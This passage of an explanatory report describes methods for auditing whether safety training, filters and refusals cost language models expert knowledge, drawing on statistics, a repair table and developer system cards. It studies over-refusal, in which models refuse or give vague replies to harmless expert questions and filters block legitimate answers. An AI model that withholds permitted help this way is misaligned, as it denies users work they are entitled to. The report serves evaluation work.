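The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows a few false alarms to find more real losses. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ at which the p-value is no larger than $0.05k/40$, and flags every field up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the alarms should be false. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0030, 0.0045 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. The auditor would flag all five fields without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg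 and two with Holm.

The free software library *evalci* (2026) can apply either method. It corrects for every comparison in the data, including any the user might prefer not to report.

Corrections make real losses harder to detect. With Bonferroni's threshold, detecting a 5-point fall takes about 660 questions per field instead of 310, or more than 26,000 for all 40 fields. Few auditors could pay experts to write that many. A cheaper plan is to screen every field with about 310 questions, then write new ones only for the fields that look worse. The screening threshold should be looser than 5%, because a real loss has to show up in both rounds to be detected. If each round catches it 80% of the time, both rounds catch it only 64% of the time.

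Combining all the fields into one large test would avoid the problem of false alarms, but could hide damage to a single field. Kübler and colleagues instead take the field with the worst result and calculate how often chance alone would produce a worst result that bad. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, the combined result was not unusual (p = 0.21), while the test of the worst result gave p = 0.014.

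Testing several training stages multiplies the comparisons again. Five versions of a model form ten pairs, or 400 comparisons across 40 fields. Comparing each version only with the one before it cuts this to 160. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test for differences among any number of models that answered the same questions, which the auditor could use to decide whether to examine a field more closely.

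### From results to repairs

| Pattern of results | Verdict | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with filters off, no answer with filters on | Blocked | Narrow the filter's rules and retrain it, or arrange access for vetted users |
| Refused or vague with filters off, but the helpful-only version answers correctly | Withheld | Add harmless expert questions with full answers to the safety training |
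| Wrong at first, but correct after rewording, solved examples or time to reason | Unreachable | Train briefly on varied questions from the field, then test on facts left out of that training |
| Wrong, but brief training restores unseen facts better than in a control model that never learned them | Unreachable | The same brief training, for longer if necessary |
| Wrong, although an earlier version knew the facts, and brief training helps no more than it helps the control model | Probably erased | Teach the facts again, or return to the earlier version and repeat the safety training with smaller steps |
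| Wrong in every version | Probably never learned | Add source material to the training, or connect the model to a reference source |
| Recall unchanged, but multi-step questions worse | Weaker reasoning | Replace stock refusals with varied ones in the model's own words, and mix in worked problems |
| Control fields fall as far as the field under test | General change | Check the prompts, software and grading before retraining anything |
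| Confidence interval includes both no change and an unacceptable fall | Undecided | Ask more questions |

One field can show several patterns at once. In the worked example, the 66 newly refused answers are a reason to change the filter or the refusal training, while the small fall on matched items is inconclusive. Teaching the model biochemistry again would waste effort, since it still has most of the knowledge.

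Some repairs take much more work than others, so a developer should check the software first, then the filter, then the refusals, and retrain on the subject itself only if wrong answers remain. If the filter blocks an answer in a subfield the developer restricts on purpose, it may be better to leave the filter alone and give approved specialists access.

Every repair also needs a new safety test, because further training on even harmless material can weaken a model's refusals. In Kaplan's study, a model refused 87% of clearly harmful requests before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 79% afterwards. With only 35 requests, that drop could be due to chance, but a developer shouldn't assume so. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter, it checked that the new version still caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

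### What developers and standards bodies cover now

OpenAI already uses several of these methods, though mostly to measure safe behaviour. Its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant compares the model with GPT-5.3 Instant in eight categories of forbidden content and applies an exact McNemar test to each. The new model did significantly worse in two categories, gore and sexual content.

The same card reports that, on the hardest set of invented biology requests, the model avoided a forbidden answer 48.1% of the time by itself and 92.3% of the time with outside monitors running. The same comparison on harmless expert questions would show how many useful answers the model withholds and how many the monitors block.

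OpenAI also reports two scores for one biology test, one as marked and one that counts every refusal and every deliberately limited answer as correct. Experts working together scored 80% on this test. GPT-5.5 Instant's first score is below 80% and its second is just above, so whether it appears to beat the experts depends on how its refusals and limited answers are counted. In the worked example, the same method would put the later model's score between 62% and 82%.

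The card has less information about expert knowledge by field. It gives separate health scores, but its check for factual errors on "high stakes" questions combines medicine, law and finance. It also compares models that may differ in their pretraining as well as their safety training, so a medical score could rise from one model to the next even if safety training caused a loss of medical knowledge.

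Standards bodies have concentrated on how to run tests. The International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, tells evaluators to measure the parts of an ability separately, run several trials and record whether safeguards were on. Its guidance doesn't cover how to write new tests, assess expert skill, test refusals or interpret the results. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 that covers analysis and reporting, but following it is voluntary.

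### What an outsider can't conclude

Many outside auditors can only send questions to a released model through its API, the interface developers use to connect their own software. A correct answer still shows that the model has the knowledge, and auditors can measure refusals by field. In the worked example, they would see 248 correct answers, 72 wrong ones and 80 refusals. Without an earlier model for comparison, they couldn't tell whether safety training had changed anything.

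They also couldn't tell which of the 72 wrong answers involved facts that had been erased, facts the model still held but couldn't retrieve, or facts it had never learned. Comparing the model with its predecessor wouldn't separate these cases, because the two may have learned different things in pretraining. The refusals are ambiguous too, unless the API reliably reports whether a filter stopped the answer. Okonkwo and colleagues treated even the model name returned by the API as only a best-effort signal of which model had replied.

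Some restrictions may be invisible from outside. At launch, Anthropic limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed out that users wouldn't notice. An outsider testing that field could have mistaken a deliberate limit for poor skill. Anthropic later changed the safeguard to pass such requests to an Opus model.

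Faults in the software that runs a model can also look like lost knowledge. When Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, its accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. A spot check with different software showed a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug. They could run that check because the model's weights are public, so an outsider couldn't do the same with a closed model.

An outside auditor without access to the weights could still reach a much firmer verdict if the developer ran the auditor's questions. The developer would need to turn the filters off, put each question to the versions of the model from before and after safety training, and return the replies.
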